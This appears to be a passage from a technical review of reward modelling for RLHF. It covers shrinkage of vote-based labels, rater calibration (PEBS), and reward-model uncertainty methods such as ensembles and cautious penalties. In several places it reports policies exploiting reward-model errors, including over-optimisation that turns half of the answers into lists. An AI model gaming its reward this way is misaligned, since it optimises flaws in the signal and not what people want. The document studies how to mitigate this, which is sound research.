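Shrinkage is equivalent to label smoothing when every pair has the same number of votes. With one vote per pair and c = 1, shrinkage gives every label a value of 1/3 or 2/3, as does label smoothing with ε = 1/3. MultiPref has four votes on every pair, so shrinkage moves all its labels by the same rule and cannot change their order. In such datasets, the number of votes per rater or per topic varies much more than the number per pair, so shrinkage is more useful for estimates about raters or topics.

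### A test with Reddit scores

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, tested the beta-binomial estimate as a training target for DPO on data from Reddit, where vote counts vary widely. With c = 1, a pair of comments with scores of 101 and 9 gets a target of 0.91, and a pair with scores of 15 and 14 gets 0.52, whereas hard labels would treat both as clear wins.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training, on prompts from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

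| Training target | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 51.6% | 35.0% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Beta-binomial estimate, c = 1 | 57.1% | 55.4% |

With LLaMA, the improvement over hard labels was large, but constant smoothing achieved about 85% of it, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the margins finite rather than from using the vote counts. With Pythia, smoothing lowered the win rate, while the beta-binomial estimate beat hard labels by only 1.1 points, less than the standard error.

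Cho and colleagues also varied c with the Pythia model. The win rate was 49.1% with c = 0.3, 57.1% with c = 1 and 53.1% with c = 10. Yet changing c from 0.3 to 1 hardly affects the targets. For scores of 14 and 9, the target moves from 0.606 to 0.600. An eight-point difference from such small changes looks more like variation between training runs than evidence for a particular prior. Cho and colleagues chose c = 1 using the same benchmark on which they report their results.

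The comparison also lacks a run with plain vote shares as soft labels, which would separate the effect of shrinkage from the effect of keeping disagreement. A second experiment suggests that shrinkage isn't the main cause of the gain. It converted GPT-4's scores, which ranged from 1 to 10, into 2^score "votes". Scores of 8 and 7 become 256 and 128 votes, so the target is 0.666 with the prior and 0.667 without it. The win rate on prompts from that dataset still rose from 50.1% to 57.4%.

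Reddit scores are also a poor substitute for raters' votes. Readers vote on single comments, not on pairs, and the score subtracts downvotes from upvotes. A comment that 50 people liked and 49 disliked has about the same score as one that a single reader liked, although the evidence behind them is very different.

### Shrinking scores from comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model complicates shrinkage because each score depends on the opponents. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, illustrate this with the NFL, the American football league, whose teams are split into two conferences and mostly play within their own. A season's results may be enough to rank teams fairly well within each conference but not to compare the two conferences. A separate error bar for each team would not show this difference in certainty.

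Ragain and colleagues therefore estimate how the errors in different scores move together. Their formula is

shrunken scores = (I − R) · fitted scores + R · u, with R = Σ(Σ + A)⁻¹.

Here Σ is the sampling covariance matrix of the fitted scores, A is the covariance matrix of the true scores, u is the common value and I is the identity matrix. R is the matrix version of V/(T + V), the weight on the common estimate, and applies to all the scores at once. The scores in this formula are positive numbers whose ratio gives the odds of winning, so they correspond to exponentials of reward scores.

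To estimate Σ, Ragain and colleagues simulate new results for the same schedule from the fitted model, refit the scores each time, and measure how much they vary. Shrinkage reduced the squared error in predicting win percentages by 16.8% in the 2016 NFL season, with 16 games per team, and by 8.8% in basketball, with 82 games per team. When they resampled the real results instead of simulating new ones, the NFL error fell by only 0.9%. Many pairs of teams had met just once, and resampling a single result always returns the same result, so the sampling variance wrongly appears to be zero, as it does for pair A.

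A third test covered baseball, where batters face pitchers. Trained on 5% of a season's data, the method reduced the error by 17.2%.

Reward data is sparser than any of these datasets. The method starts from the maximum-likelihood scores, which don't exist for an item that has only won or only lost. In the baseball data, Ragain and colleagues had to remove about 41% of the batters for this reason, though those batters accounted for only 1.6% of the at-bats. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so it has always either won or lost, and every response would have to be removed. A developer could still apply the method to a few dozen groups or features, but not to the billions of weights in a reward model, because the matrix Σ would be far too large to compute.

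### Shrinking estimates of raters

Shrinkage suits estimates of rater reliability well, because some raters judge hundreds of pairs and others only a few. Hierarchical models treat each rater's accuracy as a draw from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution together with the accuracies. This is a compromise between assuming one accuracy for everybody and estimating every rater separately, as Dawid and Skene's method does. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun et al., 2018) compares six models that differ in how far they pool information across raters and items, and in how they treat ability and difficulty. Estimates of an item's difficulty can shrink in the same way, which matters when only two or three people have judged the item.

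A prior prevents a rater with a perfect record from getting infinite weight in a vote. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on recognising emotions, gives each annotator's reliability a Beta(10,2) prior, equivalent to ten right answers and two wrong ones. If we apply this prior to accuracy, a rater with five right answers out of five has an estimated accuracy of 15/17, or 88%. The rater's weight is then log(15/2), or 2.0. A rater with three right out of five has an estimated accuracy of 76% instead of 60%.

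Beta(10,2) is a fixed prior, but Cai and Li show how to estimate the prior from the users' votes. They alternate between estimating the plausible levels of attentiveness for each user, given that user's votes and the current beta distribution, and refitting the distribution to all users together.

How much this changes the estimates depends on the dataset. Suppose raters' true accuracies average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which corresponds to about 18 imaginary votes. A rater's own record then gets a weight of 0.52 at HelpSteer3's average of 19 votes per rater, and 0.91 at MultiPref's average of 184. These figures assume the right answers are known.

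Shrinkage protects dissenting raters with few votes, because their estimates stay near the average. It does little for those with many votes.

### Choosing the common estimate

For a response pair, the obvious common value is one half, since the order of the responses is arbitrary, but this ignores the text. A better choice may be the share q that a reward model predicts from similar pairs, which gives an estimate of (k + κq)/(n + κ). With κ = 4, pair A's estimate is 0.87 if the model predicts that 80% of votes will favor the first response, and 0.53 if it predicts 30%. The prediction should come from a model that hasn't trained on the pair, because otherwise the pair's votes are counted twice.

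Shrinking estimates for topics or raters towards the overall average assumes that the topics or raters are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. Efron and Hastie point out that a baseball fan would never have pooled Clemente with 17 ordinary hitters, because he had led the league for several years. For similar reasons, Ragain and colleagues shrank pitchers and batters towards separate averages.

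Shrinkage can reverse a preference if the developer ignores a known difference between topics. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the detailed answer on 90 topics, but 30% do so on ten topics about shell commands. The overall average is 57% and T is 0.0081. A shell topic with five votes has a weight of 0.14, so its estimate averages 53%. The model would learn to prefer detailed answers on shell topics, where most people want short ones. The harm is greatest for unusual topics with few labels. Shrinking the ten topics towards their own average would avoid this reversal, but that average and the spread around it would be estimated from only ten topics.

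Dividing raters into groups is not always worthwhile. Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM's raters, including age, education and political orientation, explained how they used the rating scale. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant. Gender explained less than 2% of the variation, so separate averages for demographic groups would hardly have changed the estimates.

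People with few observations can differ as a group from those with many. Many of the batters whom Ragain and colleagues removed appear to have been pitchers, who rarely bat because they bat badly. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found the lowest estimated reliability mainly among raters who had labelled few pairs. Much of that may be noise, but some of these raters may have stopped early, or been dismissed, because they did poor work. Shrinking their estimates towards the average would then overrate them. A developer could check this by giving some of them more pairs to label, and use a lower common estimate for such raters if they turn out to be less accurate.

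## The case for measuring the model's uncertainty and acting cautiously

Shrinkage turns pair A's two votes into an estimated share of about 67%, but a reward model trained on that target does not record how few votes the estimate is based on. Soft labels, reliability weights and extra pairs also produce only a single score for each response. Other researchers argue that no way of combining votes can make up for missing ones. They estimate the possible error in each score and lower the uncertain scores before training a policy on them.

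This matters most for responses that no rater has judged, which include nearly everything a policy writes during training. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that many settings of a network's weights can fit a finite dataset about equally well but score new text differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of 3 billion parameters each on the same summarisation data, using different random seeds. The models' accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models that also differed in pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

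The KL penalty doesn't address this directly, because it restrains every departure from the starting model, including those towards responses that the votes clearly support. A penalty on uncertainty should restrain the policy only where the evidence is weak.

### Ensembles and dropout

The most common way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how far their scores differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same data, varying only the data order and the random starting weights of the final layer, or head, which computes the score. The models should give similar scores where many pairs bear on a question, but the scores spread out where few do, because the random differences still affect the result. Gleave and Irving made their models vary more by randomly weighting each pair 2 or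 0, separately for each model, so each model learned from about half of the pairs.

Comparing scores across models requires care, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between a model's scores. If one model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6, the models agree on the margin but their scores are offset by 5 points. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which would pull both models towards 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, treats this step as crucial and often overlooked. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports variances of 3 to 14 between ten models' scores for the same response, but any remaining offsets would inflate these variances. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) makes a similar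 measurement using the difference between two responses' scores, where the offsets cancel.

Five full models need five times the memory and computation of one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises this objection and proposes estimating uncertainty from a single model. Two other kinds of ensemble need less memory and computation. One shares a single frozen language model and trains only several heads. The other trains several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the network's layers. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found adapters more effective than linear heads against over-optimisation.

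Heads that share a network and a dataset can easily converge on the same answer. To counter this, *RewardUQ* penalizes each head's distance from its own random starting weights. This is the weight penalty from the previous section with a different target for each head. Plentiful data outweighs the penalty and makes the heads converge, but weights that the data barely affect stay near their separate starting points, so the spread between heads reflects how much the data determined the weights.

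Dropout needs only one trained model. At prediction time, it switches off a random selection of the network's features, computes the score, and repeats this with new selections. The standard deviation of the scores is the uncertainty estimate, which also depends on how many features the developer chooses to switch off. Many more methods exist. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) presents a model that predicts quantiles of the reward and compares it with fourteen other methods.

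### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head replaces repeated predictions with a formula. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numerical features, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θᵀz. Before training, each weight in θ has a normal prior centred on zero with variance 1/λ, which amounts to the ridge penalty described earlier. After training, a normal distribution around the fitted weights approximates the range of plausible ones. The standard deviation of a score is then

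u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ w · (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two responses in a pair, and w is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Each pair adds to H in the direction in which its responses differ. Since u depends on the inverse of H, u is large in directions that few pairs cover.

For example, suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs only one response is direct, and in each of 20 other pairs only one has correct Bash syntax. Let each feature be 1 or 0, with λ = 1 and P = 70% throughout, so w is 0.21. The entry in H is 1 + 210 = 211 for directness and 1 + 4.2 = 5.2 for Bash syntax. A response with only directness has an uncertainty of 1/√211, or 0.07, and one with only correct Bash syntax has 1/√5.2, or 0.44. A feature on which no pair differs keeps the prior's uncertainty of 1.

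The same method distinguishes pair A from pair B. If we fit each pair on its own with the penalty m²/2 and count every vote, pair A's margin is 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.83, and pair B's is 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The margins are close, but pair A's could easily be negative.

The votes affect H only through w, so u mainly measures the amount of evidence rather than whether raters agreed. Lopsided pairs count for less, since w is only 0.02 when P = 98%. *RewardUQ* omits w to save computation, so its H depends only on which pairs the raters saw. This suits a measure of ignorance, but it assumes lopsided pairs are as informative as close ones.

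### Ignorance and disagreement

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian heads are all meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* separates it from aleatoric uncertainty with a standard identity. If P is a model's predicted probability that a new vote will be 1 rather than 0, the variance of that vote is the variance of P across models (the epistemic part) plus the average of P(1 − P) (the aleatoric part).

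Suppose two models both predict that 50% of raters will prefer the first response. The variance between them is 0 and the average of P(1 − P) is 0.25, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model predicts 10% and the other 90%, the variance between them is 0.16 and the average of P(1 − P) is 0.09. The total is again 0.25, but now most of it is epistemic. A single reward model that predicted 50% could not distinguish these cases.

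Models that predict their own variance, like the Gaussian models discussed earlier, are meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built one such model, URM, from Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Its head predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and is trained on the attribute scores in HelpSteer2. The reward is a weighted sum of the attributes, and the aleatoric uncertainty is the sum of their variances.

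Lou and colleagues tried two training losses for URM. The first, maximum likelihood, makes the recorded scores as probable as possible under the predicted distribution. The second draws a random score from that distribution and minimises its squared distance from the recorded score. On average, this squared distance equals the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so the network can lower the loss by predicting less variance. Models trained with the second loss scored 1.2 and 2.3 points higher on RewardBench from two starting models, but Lou and colleagues used maximum likelihood wherever they needed the uncertainty.

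URME, an ensemble of three URMs trained with different random seeds, measures epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between any two of the models' rewards. Developers can discard responses with high uncertainty or penalise those above a threshold.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which learns from ordinary preference pairs without attribute scores. PURM gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. To predict the probability that one response beats another, it draws a reward at random from each distribution, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference, and averages the result over repeated draws. As in other Gaussian models, a larger variance pulls this probability towards 50%.

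PURM doesn't use the standard deviation itself as its uncertainty, because a standard deviation of 10 is large if typical rewards differ by 1 and negligible if they differ by 10,000. It measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the overlap is

√( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) ).

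It is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distributions far apart. The uncertainty u is the average overlap, and PPO maximises the mean reward minus λu. (This λ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the Bayesian prior.)

PURM's overlap measure can penalize an ordinary response more than one with an unusually high and imprecise score, which is what a policy exploiting the reward model would produce. Suppose most responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response with these values has an overlap of 1 with them, while one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 has an overlap of only 0.31 and so gets a smaller penalty. During training, PURM compares each response with up to 10,000 recent ones, so the effect should fade if the whole policy moves to high, imprecise scores.

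In practice, these models do not separate ignorance from disagreement cleanly. URM's supposedly aleatoric variance was much larger on arithmetic problems, which Lou and colleagues used as unfamiliar inputs. PURM's uncertainty responds to both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar text. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues reversed a growing share of its training labels, its uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell. It was also 48% to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat.

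### Three ways to combine an ensemble

After several models score a response, a developer has to combine their scores into one reward. Coste and colleagues compared the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to two invented responses, with λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n.

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
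| Scores from five models | 2.5, 2.4, 2.2, 2.1, −1.2 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 |
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Worst member | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.61 | 0.99 |

Response X scores higher under the mean, and Y scores higher under both cautious rules. Coste and colleagues don't count the mean as cautious, because one model that greatly overrates a response can still raise its average enough that the policy learns to produce it. The worst-member rule prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. It needs no λ, but one mistakenly low score can give a good response a low reward. It also becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the models' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

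Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean uses all the scores, but the right λ depends on their scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores. They also tried the median, and found the worst-member rule inferior overall.

### Deriving the penalty

Coste and colleagues chose λ by experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. They treat the reward of a response as a distribution p and imagine an adversary who replaces it with a worse distribution Q. The adversary wants the average reward to be low but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

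cautious reward = minimum over Q of [ average reward under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ].

If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adversary's best move is to shift the whole distribution down by some distance d without changing its shape. The KL divergence for this shift is d²/(2σ²), so the total is

μ − d + β · d² / (2σ²).

Its slope with respect to d is zero when d = σ²/β. Putting this value back into the total gives

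cautious reward = μ − σ² / (2β).

With β = 1, a response with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a cautious reward of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.70, while one with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 1.0 − 0.02 = 0.98. If the starting model is equally likely to write either, the best policy gives the first response 55% of the time under the plain means and 43% of the time under the cautious rewards.

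For a distribution of any shape, the adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by a factor proportional to e^(−r/β), which gives more weight to low rewards. The cautious reward is then

−β · log( average of e^(−r/β) ).

The three older rules follow from this formula. In an ensemble, the models' scores count as equally likely rewards. When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary from moving it, so the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst member, so the result is the lowest score. In between, the normal approximation gives the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

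The approximation can be poor when one model disagrees strongly with the rest. For response X, the exact formula gives 1.49, 0.29 and −1.04 at β = 10, 1 and 0.1, while the approximation gives 1.50, 0.61 and −8.30. The last figure is far below the lowest of the five models' scores, −1.20, so no weighted average of those scores could produce it.

With a linear head, the normal rule also limits how much a policy can gain by exaggerating a feature. Suppose each unit of a feature adds 0.8 to the reward, and h is the feature's entry in H. A response with t units scores 0.8t − t²/(2βh), which peaks at t = 0.8βh. With β = 0.1, the peak is at about 17 units for directness, which 1,000 pairs support, and at 0.4 units for Bash syntax, which only 20 support. Without the penalty, the second term, the score would keep rising with t. Real networks usually rescale their features, which already limits exaggeration,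 so the contrast would be less extreme.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula saves developers from choosing λ separately only if the adversary's β equals the β they already chose for the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity, but note that they do different jobs and need not match. This choice has large effects. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their PPO runs, for which the formula gives a λ of 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may have been compensating for badly calibrated variances, but they offer no experiments with the derived value.

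Caution is also an assumption. Hahami and colleagues derive the opposite rule, μ + σ²/(2β), by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging it over the uncertain reward. This optimistic rule scores the two responses 1.70 and 1.02, compared with 0.70 and 0.98 under the cautious rule. If the estimated distributions were exactly right, using the plain mean would maximise the expected reward for a given KL penalty, without either adjustment. The case for caution is that the distributions are probably wrong, and that optimisation will push the policy towards responses whose rewards are overestimated.

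The penalty uses a variance estimated from only a few models. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical relative error is √(2/4), or 71%, and with ten it is 47%. Some responses with highly uncertain rewards will therefore get much too small a penalty because the models' scores happen to be close.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Models can also agree for reasons other than chance. Gleave and Irving treated one reward model's predictions as the true preferences and trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model, so they could measure each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They suspect the models were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model.

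Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation by pretraining five language models from scratch with different seeds. Ensembles of these models were more robust than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, but the models in them still shared errors. When the researchers trained a policy on one such ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. The researchers explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same problem with dropout.

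Defenders can reply that better methods would explicitly measure how far a response is from the training data, as Eisenstein and colleagues recommend. A Bayesian linear head does this to some extent, but only through the features of one language model. If those features don't distinguish a new kind of response from a familiar one, u stays small.

None of these uncertainty measures detects a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for longer responses. The models will all learn this bias, and their uncertainty will be low because many labels support it, even though those labels are misleading.

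### Good responses that look unfamiliar

Caution can also suppress a response that is good but unusual. In the example with β = 1, the response with the higher mean has a 58% chance of being better if the two distributions are independent and correct, yet the cautious rule ranks it lower. Lou and colleagues saw a version of this problem in practice when their strictest thresholds left PPO with too few usable responses and produced weaker policies than a looser threshold did.

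One reply is to treat high uncertainty as a reason to collect votes. A developer could train the policy cautiously while sending the most uncertain responses to raters. Their votes would then shrink the penalty on any responses that turned out to be good. *RewardUQ* lists several recent methods of this kind. In an early test, Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 random pairs and labelled the one on which their ensemble disagreed most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. However, their ensemble's disagreement tracked its errors poorly, so the result may be due more to the ensemble than to the strategy.

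An uncertainty penalty changes the policy only if it changes how responses to the same prompt compare. If every response to an unfamiliar Bash request is equally uncertain, the penalty lowers all their scores by the same amount and has no effect. Discarding uncertain data, by contrast, could remove most of the training pairs for unfamiliar requests. For DPO, Lou and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty.

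### Divided opinions and bland answers

If the measured variance includes real disagreement between people, the penalty favours answers that nobody objects to. Suppose half the readers rate a satirical story 3 and the other half rate it −1, so its mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 2. A plain story has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 1, the satire gets a cautious reward of −1.00 and the plain story gets 0.48, although readers rate the satire higher on average. Collecting more votes would not remove this penalty.

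Lou and colleagues argue that high uncertainty of either kind makes a reward prediction unreliable. That doesn't hold for pair B, where a hundred votes give a fairly precise estimate of a 70–30 split.

The natural remedy is to penalise only epistemic uncertainty. Models that have all learned the same 50–50 split agree with each other, so an ensemble need not penalise the satire. URM's predicted variance and PURM's overlap both respond to disagreement in the data, so a penalty based on either can still penalise it.

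Some developers may want to penalise disagreement anyway. If half of the raters consider a response harmful, its average score may not justify giving it. How much weight the objectors should have is a judgement that more data cannot settle. Developers who want to penalise disagreement could keep that penalty separate from the one for having few votes.

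## Whether these methods reduce over-trust in small samples

A method that gives too much weight to small samples makes predictions that later ratings contradict. Researchers can test for this by hiding some ratings, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. Three papers from 2026 come closest to such a test, though none trains a reward model on human-labeled pairs with varying numbers of votes.

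### A scale for each rater

People use rating scales differently. One PRISM participant may give a decent answer 80 out of 100 while another gives it 55. PEBS, an application of the shrinkage rule, corrects for such habits without retraining the reward model. Raj models a rater's score for a response as

score = α · r + β + noise,

where r is the reward model's score for the response. The slope α is the number of rating points this rater gives per unit of reward, and the offset β is the rating for a response with a reward of zero. The procedure is:

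1. Train one reward model on everybody's preferences and use it to score every response.
2. Fit a separate line to each rater's ratings by least squares.
3. Calculate the sampling variance V of each slope, σ² / (n · Var(r)), where n is the number of ratings, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Var(r) is the variance of the reward scores of the responses that the person rated. A slope is therefore uncertain if someone rated few responses, or only responses with similar scores.
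4. Estimate the true variance T of the slopes across raters, and average the slopes with weights of 1/V.
5. Move each slope towards that average, keeping a share T/(T + V) of the rater's own value. Do the same for the offsets.

On PRISM, Raj estimates a noise standard deviation of 23.5 points and a variance of 115.7 in rater offsets. If each rater's reward scores average zero, the sampling variance of a rater's offset after n ratings is 23.5²/n, so the population average counts as much as about five ratings (23.5²/115.7). If a rater appears to score 20 points above average, their scores are corrected by about 10 points after five ratings and 18 after 45.

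The test covered 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each. Raj fitted the lines on four-fifths of each person's ratings, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rating had been predicted. The reward model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, had already been trained on preferences from most of these people, which may have improved every version's predictions in the table. Errors are root-mean-square, in points out of 100.

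| Calibration | Error | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One shared line | 25.52 | – |
| Shrunken slopes only | – | 0.74% lower |
| Separate lines without shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| Shrunken offsets only | – | 7.46% lower |
| PEBS, shrunken slopes and offsets | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 7.59% to 9.42%. Most of the gain comes from giving each rater their own line. Shrinkage reduces the error by only a further 1.7% compared with separate lines. PRISM has about 46 ratings per participant, enough for a rater to keep about 90% of their own offset, so shrinkage changes the estimates little.

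Nearly all of the gain also comes from the offsets. The gain persisted when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they contained no information about the responses. PEBS therefore mainly estimates how generous or harsh each rater is.

The effect on small samples is clearer when each rater has fewer ratings. Separate lines for each rater needed 20 ratings per rater to match the shared line, while PEBS did better than the shared line with five or more. This is good evidence that shrinkage reduces over-trust. With about three ratings, however, PEBS did worse than the shared line, and Raj recommends using the shared line until a rater has five.

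In theory, this should not happen, because a shrunken estimate with the right weight has a lower expected squared error than the population average, however few ratings a person has given. The setback suggests that PEBS estimates the variances poorly in very small samples, where accurate estimates matter most.

Estimating T seems to add little error to the slopes when there are many raters. In simulations matched to PRISM, it increased their squared error on average by only 0.2% with 1,394 raters and about 4% with 100. Raj proves a bound on this increase, but for PRISM the bound's main term allows an increase of about 38%.

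### How far the PEBS result extends

PRISM participants rated several responses in each conversation, so a random split puts ratings from the same conversation into both the fitting and the test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. P-GenRM, a method that groups users around learned prototypes, reached 8.13% on the same test, though it needs extra computation for each prediction. PEBS had a gain of 7.55% when it was fitted on earlier ratings and tested on later ones.

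PEBS cannot improve accuracy in choosing between two responses, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order of a rater's scores. Accuracy was 68.34% with and without shrinkage. PEBS can still change the size of a predicted margin, and the Bradley-Terry log-loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of cases produced the improvement. Raj attributes the improvement to raters with unusual offsets, which is puzzling, because an offset cancels when we subtract one of a rater's scores from another. Only the slope can change a margin, and shrinking the slopes alone reduced the rating error by less than 1%.

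PEBS is best at correcting for a rater's tendency to be harsh or generous. That tendency doesn't affect the pairwise votes used to train some reward models, because a harsh rater and a generous one can cast identical votes.

The result on MultiPref supports the same conclusion. Raj derived a formula that uses the number of ratings per rater and the estimated variances to forecast the gain. On four datasets of numerical scores, including PRISM, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gains. On MultiPref, which is the closest of these datasets to ordinary reward-model data, raters chose among five grades of preference. The forecast gain there was 17.96%, but the observed gain was 0.47%. Raj explains that such graded answers violate the assumption of normally distributed effects.

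Results on other numerical ratings are mostly positive. On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, although shrinking only the slopes or only the offsets increased it. On OASST2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, the improvement was 1.21%. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS helped with all three reward models that Raj tried.

The large reversals occurred in a different kind of test, in which Raj treated HelpSteer2's five quality attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained on coherence scores, PEBS cut the coherence error by 42% for Phi-3 but raised it by 171% for Llama 3 8B and by 110% for Yi 1.5 34B, which has a similar architecture. Llama and Yi gave most responses nearly the same score, which leaves little information for fitting a line. Raj reports this as a correlation and doesn't claim that it caused the reversals.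 The results are a reason for caution when applying PEBS to a reward model whose scores barely vary, but they provide little evidence about how PEBS handles real people.

PEBS comes from a single-author paper at a 2026 ICML workshop, and no independent team appears to have replicated it. Suitable data is scarce, and *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate responses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) adjust ratings of summaries for each rater's severity, which resembles PEBS's offset, but with a different statistical model.

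Other work on PRISM gives less reason to expect gains from modelling individuals. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) models each user's reward as a combination of a few shared components. When the researchers planted artificial individual preferences in PRISM's response pairs, the method recovered them, but on the unmodified data the individual terms did not reliably improve prediction. This is compatible with PEBS's result if PRISM's participants differ mainly in how high they score responses and less in which ones they prefer, or if their preferences differ too little to detect with so few comparisons.

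*EXACT* (2026) includes a baseline that trains a separate reward adapter for each of ten PRISM users on that person's own preference pairs, about 20 on average. Across three base models, these adapters predicted 50% to 59% of preferences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Raj's shared reward model reached 64% on people who were not in its training data. The test sets differ, but a model trained on other people's pooled preferences seems to predict someone's preferences better than a large model fitted to 20 of their own pairs.

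### Testing the uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty penalty can reduce over-trust only if the estimated uncertainty is high for the scores that are unreliable. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random selections in a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian linear head.

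The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs labeled by a language model. They also trained on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested all the models on RewardBench. They started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs.

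Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − bu to r + bu for a chosen multiplier b. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Suppose the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, b is 2 and both uncertainties are 0.3. The intervals run from 0.4 to 1.6 and from −0.4 to 0.8, so they overlap. The difference between the scores could be as low as −0.4 or as high as 2.0, which puts the probability that the first response wins between 40% and 88%. If both uncertainties were 0.1, the intervals would not overlap and the prediction would count as confident.

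*RewardUQ* ranks methods by how often they are confidently right and how seldom they are confidently wrong. With an accuracy of a, the score is

(confident and right) / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / (1 − a + 0.2 · a).

For example, two models might both be right on 80% of pairs. One is confidently right on 50% of all pairs and confidently wrong on 4%, for a score of 0.48. The other is confidently right on 70% and confidently wrong on 15%, for a score of 0.42. The second model scores lower because too many of its confident answers are wrong.

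A second measure, expected calibration error, compares predicted probabilities with observed win rates. If a model gives the first response about an 80% chance of winning in each of 1,000 pairs and that response wins 700 of them, the gap for this group is 10 percentage points. The error is the average gap over all groups, weighted by group size. A version for intervals counts a gap only when the observed win rate falls outside the predicted bounds.

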